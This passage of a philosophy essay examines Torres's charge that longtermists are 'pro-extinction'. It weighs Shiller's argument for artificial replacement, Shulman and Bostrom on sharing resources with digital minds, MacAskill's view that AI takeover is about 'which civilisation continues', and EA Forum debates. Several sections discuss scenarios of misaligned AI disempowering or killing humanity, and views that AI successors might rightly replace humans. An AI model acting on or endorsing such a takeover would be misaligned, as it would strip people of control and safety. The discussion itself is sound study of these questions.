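But if humans died out over several generations because people chose to have fewer children, hardly anyone alive would lose very much, and a person-affecting view would give little reason to object. Such a view also stops protecting humans once digital beings exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that existing digital beings have interests like anybody else's, so person-affecting principles no longer count against them. A strict person-affecting view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake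 of future generations, which is why most people reject it. One could instead give existing people some extra weight, but a large enough gain for new beings could still outweigh their loss.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues openly for the conclusion that Torres attributes to longtermists. His argument goes roughly as follows:

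1. We will be able to build artificial creatures that are conscious and resemble us in every other way that matters morally.
2. We will be able to give them much better lives than ours, without ageing, cruelty or unfulfillable desires.
3. Humans use land, energy and effort that would do more good if they went to these creatures.
4. Humanity could die out at a comparatively small cost to the people now alive.
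5. If a modest sacrifice by us would make the lives of future generations much better, we ought to make it, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
6. We should therefore engineer our own extinction, once such creatures are possible.

The fifth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the closest to longtermism. He defends it by comparison with climate change. Most of us think it wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving our descendants a much worse world, even if different descendants would have existed had we acted otherwise. Shiller can't find a good reason to accept this but deny that we should make the future better when we can do so with little sacrifice. His argument also doesn't rely on the total view, since someone who cared only that future people be as well off as possible could accept every step.

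Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children, or having artificial children instead, with the last humans enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He doesn't say we have an obligation to do this, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say over what kind of children to have. If some right or duty outweighs the benefit to future beings, the argument shows only that there is some reason to favour extinction. He also says sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, perhaps that we could ever know whether an artificial creature was conscious.

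The third premise is the weakest. Shiller considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, and replies that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. That would be enough to prevent extinction in any of Torres's senses. If a few small communities would use almost no resources, scarcity may be a reason to reduce the human population but is hardly a reason to eliminate it.

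### Is there enough for everyone?

Torres's claim that extinction neutralism amounts to pro-extinctionism in practice also relies on scarcity, since posthumans would make better use of the resources we consume. Suppose a unit of energy produces 1 unit of wellbeing if a human uses it and 100 if a posthuman does. Giving it to the posthuman instead of the human adds 99 units of wellbeing. Someone who cares about total wellbeing, and not about who enjoys it, should therefore keep moving energy to posthumans until humans have none left.

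Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital beings might get more wellbeing out of the same resources than humans do, and the difference could well be large. Digital beings could copy themselves quickly, live on few resources, or think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting many years of experience into one. Engineers might give them pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital beings for a year. Even if each of those beings fared no better than a human, that would be 120 times as much life for the same energy.

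Yet they also give the best answer to Torres's argument, in a paper that predates the 2023 version of the charge. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital beings, and giving 99.99 percent to digital beings and 0.01 percent to humans. On the total view, the third is about 99.99 percent as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, the third may be more than 90 percent as good as the first, because digital beings would make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01 percent of it would still be a hundred times what the world produces now.

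This is a strong reply to the claim that coexistence must fail because humans need so many resources. Each person would use a lot, but humanity's total could be a negligible share of what the civilisation has. A civilisation that gave even slight weight to human survival, or to keeping a promise made before it existed, would have enough reason to provide that share.

### What protects humans if only the total counts?

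Someone who cared only about total welfare would not give up 0.01 percent of the resources to preserve humanity. In World B, that share supports a billion digital beings, whose lives would matter to them. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this follows from a simple utilitarian perspective, on which, they write, once such beings exist we should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

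They recommend sharing for other reasons. We might be wrong about ethics, people hold different moral views, and a compromise makes conflict less likely. These are good reasons for a group that is deciding what to build while it still has power, but worse ones for digital beings that already hold power, are confident in the total view, and have nothing to fear from us. For humans to be safe then, the digital beings must accept some principle besides maximising the total, such as a right not to be deprived of the means to live.

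Even ordinary principles of fairness could harm humans if digital beings multiplied quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a universal basic income shared equally between humans and digital beings could then fall below what a human needs to survive, and that an enormous digital majority could vote to change the rules on property. They suggest limiting digital reproduction, and argue that we would accept similar limits for ourselves if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital beings who want to uphold protections for humans. That might work, but it raises the question of whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind to consent to an arrangement that favours its makers.

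The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, thinks the danger gives humans a moral reason to oppose creating such posthumans. Not creating them would be safer for us, but Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many views that value creating good lives, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would lose so much of the future's potential value. Torres has a point here, since a longtermist who holds such a view has to regard a permanently human future as a disaster, however well the humans in it live. But it doesn't follow that humans should disappear, because a world with both populations could avoid that loss.

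### Which civilisation continues?

Effective altruists disagree about how much of this to accept. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some users have argued that human extinction caused by AI would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, because the AIs could build a valuable civilisation of their own. At least one commenter has replied that digital minds would not be persons, and that a long future for biological beings on Earth would be worth far more.

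MacAskill is closer to the first group than many readers of his book might expect. He thinks it is a mistake to group AI takeover with other risks of human extinction, because the AIs would continue civilisation. He writes that the issue is "which civilisation continues", and he considers it an open question how good or bad the AIs' civilisation would be. In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, he considers a society of AIs that reason morally and remain open to changing their minds, and says he feels "clueless" about whether it would be better or worse than a world tied to human values.

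Torres could fairly cite this as evidence that, for MacAskill, the survival of *Homo sapiens* does not settle which outcome is better. But being clueless about which is better is different from not caring. The note is also about control of the world, which humans might lose without dying out.

The forecaster elifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, thinks MacAskill is far too relaxed about AI takeover. MacAskill put the chance of a takeover this century by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals we didn't intend, at around 3 percent. elifland put it at 35 percent, and was at least 95 percent confident that the resulting civilisation would be bad, since most goals an AI might end up with would lead to a nearly worthless world. This view gives humans no more protection in principle than MacAskill's, because the objection is that the successors would probably be bad, and it would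 weaken if someone learned how to build good ones.

By 2025 MacAskill was worrying about how humans would live alongside AI successors, even good ones. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, that we are heading towards a world of humans and trillions of AI beings with no vision of how the two could coexist ethically. He said that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue what that good society looks like". In *Better Futures*, published the same year, he allowed that AI systems might run a near-best society but did not say what place humans would have in it.

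## Does working to prevent human extinction answer the charge?

MacAskill may be unsure what place humans would have among digital beings, but he and other longtermists have spent years trying to stop humans from being wiped out. They have argued for better defences against engineered pandemics, steps to make nuclear war less likely and more research on AI safety. An obvious reply to Torres is that it makes no sense to call people pro-extinction when preventing human extinction is one of their top priorities.

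How much this reply proves depends on why longtermists want to prevent extinction. Their two main reasons are that future people would never be born and that people alive now would die.

### Future lives and present lives

Parfit illustrated the importance of future people by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. In a world of 8 billion people, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first. But those 80 million could eventually have rebuilt civilisation, and on MacAskill's estimate of the size of the future, they might have had quadrillions of descendants.

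Parfit's comparison assumes that nothing else would take our place, which MacAskill doubts. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not evolve to rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, human extinction would leave our part of the cosmos empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 percent less than Parfit's comparison suggests, if the replacements were as good as us. Someone who cared only about the size and quality of future civilisation would have no reason to prevent human extinction if an equally good replacement were certain.

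The argument from present lives doesn't have this problem. US government agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per life saved. In March 2025 MacAskill applied this figure to a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States. With about 330 million Americans, cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average, which is worth $3.3 trillion. MacAskill said only that the reduction was worth over $1 trillion, and repeated this in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025).

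Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on sharing the world with digital minds, has developed a more careful version with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Their calculation runs as follows:

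1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
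4. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.
5. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it is worth funding.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. The programme therefore passes the test even without counting any benefit to future generations.

The most doubtful number is the 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that it is a low bar. On their other assumptions, the programme would still break even at about 0.06 points. Some Forum users also doubt that we can learn much about the death of everyone from a figure designed for comparing road safety measures. But the moral point does not depend on the dollar figures. A catastrophe would be terrible for the billions of people it killed, and no less so if brilliant posthumans later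 replaced them.

### Which extinction are they preventing?

Torres can accept all of this and reply that longtermists are trying to prevent only final extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors. Until posthumans exist, a disaster that wiped out our species would also end "humanity" in Ord's broad sense. Anyone who hopes for posthuman successors therefore has to keep *Homo sapiens* alive until those successors exist.

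Four cases help to show how much of the dispute this answer affects.

| Case | Does it kill people? | Does preventing it protect *Homo sapiens*? | Do Torres and longtermists both want to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic kills everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| A nuclear war and the famine after it kill everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| A hostile AI takes over and kills everyone | yes | yes | yes, with rare exceptions |
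| Humans gradually die out after benign successors arrive | no | yes | Torres does; many longtermists may not |

Longtermists who work to prevent pandemics or nuclear war are protecting *Homo sapiens*, whatever they hope will happen in ten thousand years, so "pro-extinction" is the wrong description of what they are doing now. For example, a vaccine works equally well whether or not the person who funded it hopes that everyone's mind will eventually be uploaded.

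The work is much less useful as evidence of their values, though. Dan Faggella wants a "Worthy Successor" to take our place, and he too would have reason to stop a pandemic that struck before anyone had built one. If Faggella and Ord both have good reasons to support the same vaccine research, supporting it can't show which of them wants humans replaced. Their responses to the gradual decline would show this, but nobody can currently prevent that decline or bring it about. The argument from present lives doesn't apply to the decline either, because nobody dies early in it.

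The hostile AI is less straightforward than the pandemic or the war, because it would probably leave a civilisation of AIs behind. MacAskill suspects that most readers of Forethought's essay think this civilisation would be worse than ours, but a utilitarian who disagreed might side with the AIs.

At least one famous utilitarian, Peter Singer, has said something close to this. In the comments under MacAskill's post, a reader quotes an exchange between Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen imagined aliens who might do away with us and be happier on Earth than we are, and said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on their side. Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one." Another reader called this "pretty chilling". Singer was talking about an imaginary war, but it is hard to see why his answer would change if the aliens were AIs.

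The deaths of the 8 billion people now alive matter to a utilitarian like Singer, but enough happiness among their replacements can outweigh them. The argument from present lives is therefore a dependable objection to a takeover only if it includes something like a right not to be killed for the benefit of one's replacements.

### Surviving and flourishing

Longtermists have also begun to disagree about whether preventing extinction should be their priority. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. As Shulman and Thornley explain, he reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent and the risk from nuclear war at 0.1 percent, although he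 thought a full-scale nuclear war had about a 5 percent chance of happening. These estimates concern the loss of humanity's potential, so they aren't the odds that *Homo sapiens* will die out.

MacAskill argued in *Better Futures* that there may be more to gain from improving the future than from making sure we have one. Suppose we have an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and the future will be only 10 percent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve if we do. MacAskill says both numbers are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best feasible value. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the threats alone but making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, improving the future could gain 36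 times as much as ensuring survival.

Yet MacAskill places the two only "in the same ballpark". He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that a larger problem can be worse to work on if nobody knows how to solve it. He adds that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting numbers. In a later comment, MacAskill imagines someone who thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of taking over, and that other problems will halve the value of the future if it doesn't. Eliminating the risk of takeover would then raise the expected value of the future from 5 percent of the best possible to 50 percent, while solving all the other problems would raise it only to 10 percent. MacAskill himself puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10 percent.

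The word "survival" is ambiguous here as well. MacAskill counts humanity as not surviving if valueless AIs permanently disempower it, even if they leave everyone alive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas. Torres and the longtermists would presumably both hate this outcome, even though *Homo sapiens* avoids extinction.

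*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk that bioterrorists kill everyone this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 percent, through more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that the world government is the worse option, because the future would have only 95 percent of its possible value, whereas without the world government there is a 99 percent chance of getting the full value.

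The essay does accept a higher risk of human extinction for the sake of a better future. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 percent risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and those deaths count for almost nothing in a comparison that covers the whole future of civilisation. Shulman and Thornley's method would give them far more weight. However, the essay accepts the risk to preserve freedom and diversity, which many people with no interest in posthumans have thought worth dying for.

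Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it is not, at least in standard population models. A commenter on the Forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that the post's version of the principle was much stronger than the one the commenter had believed, and that the post never argued directly that looking for alternatives would do more good than following Maxipok.

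### The Existential Choices Debate Week

The Effective Altruism Forum had already held a public debate on this disagreement. During its *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users placed their icons on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that extra effort does more good when it goes towards "reducing the chance of our extinction" than towards improving the futures in which we survive. They could also add a comment explaining their position. MacAskill and four other guests took questions in a live written discussion, the *Existential Choices Symposium*.

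The organisers defined "our" as referring to all intelligent life that originates on Earth. They said that if conscious AIs killed every human and went on to live good lives, that would not count as extinction. This clearly illustrates Torres's claim that longtermists use "extinction" in an unusual sense. But the organisers didn't say that such an outcome would be acceptable, and they suggested that anyone who thought it both bad and likely might have a reason to vote against the statement. One user found the definition so far from ordinary usage that they ignored it when voting.

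About eighty comments in the discussion thread displayed a vote, and roughly two thirds of these leaned towards disagreement. MacAskill pointed out that under the organisers' definition, stopping a superintelligence from killing off *Homo sapiens* counts as improving the future, so someone who cared only about preventing that could vote against the statement. The votes therefore don't show that most of the people who leaned towards disagreement cared little about human survival.

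A few commenters wrote that human extinction would not be bad in itself, either because preventing suffering is what matters or because there is no value in creating new people. Neither reason involves wanting posthumans to replace us, and someone who saw no value in creating new people would have little reason to want a future full of digital beings.

### What AI safety protects

A year later, Hutchinson (2026) tried to explain the change of priorities in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She suggests that longtermists have become more hopeful about aligning AI and more worried that a few humans will use it to seize power. She is not sure the change is justified, and suspects she is partly following the mood around her.

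MacAskill replied that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future" and not about extinction in the relevant sense, since AIs that disempowered us would almost certainly still settle space. He estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an event this century would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars.

This is awkward for anyone who answers Torres by pointing to work on extinction risk. AI was the largest risk on Ord's list, and MacAskill says in the same thread that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put far more money and labour into AI safety than into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If AI safety isn't extinction prevention, the best-known example of that work no longer supports the original reply. A defender would have to say instead that longtermists want humans to stay in control. That is arguably a better answer, because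 humans who control their future can choose to remain human, a choice they might not have if they merely survived.

MacAskill also thinks people would probably survive a takeover. He puts the chance that our species would last beyond 2100 at more than 50 percent, and perhaps at 80 percent or more. Current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AIs with a slight wish to keep humans around would be enough. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. But if MacAskill is right about hostile AIs, Torres's forecast that even benign posthumans would get rid of us to save resources is harder to believe.

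The move from survival to flourishing may change less in practice than the debate suggests. The Forum user jackva objected to the debate week, arguing that few projects predictably serve only one of these aims. For example, research that keeps an AI from seizing power could both save everyone's life and lead to a better society.

Where the aims differ, work on flourishing is closer to Torres's real concern, since it includes deciding what rights digital beings should have. A reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that giving them rights might immediately disempower humans, because they would greatly outnumber us. Another answered that a world full of happy digital beings would still be flourishing. A decision like this could begin the gradual decline of *Homo sapiens*, and longtermists have not agreed on how to make it. When MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security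 in February 2026, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine priorities, pandemics and other biological risks fifth, and the wellbeing and rights of AIs seventh. Securing a lasting place for humans alongside digital beings was not a separate option, although it could fall under "post-AGI governance", which tied for third.
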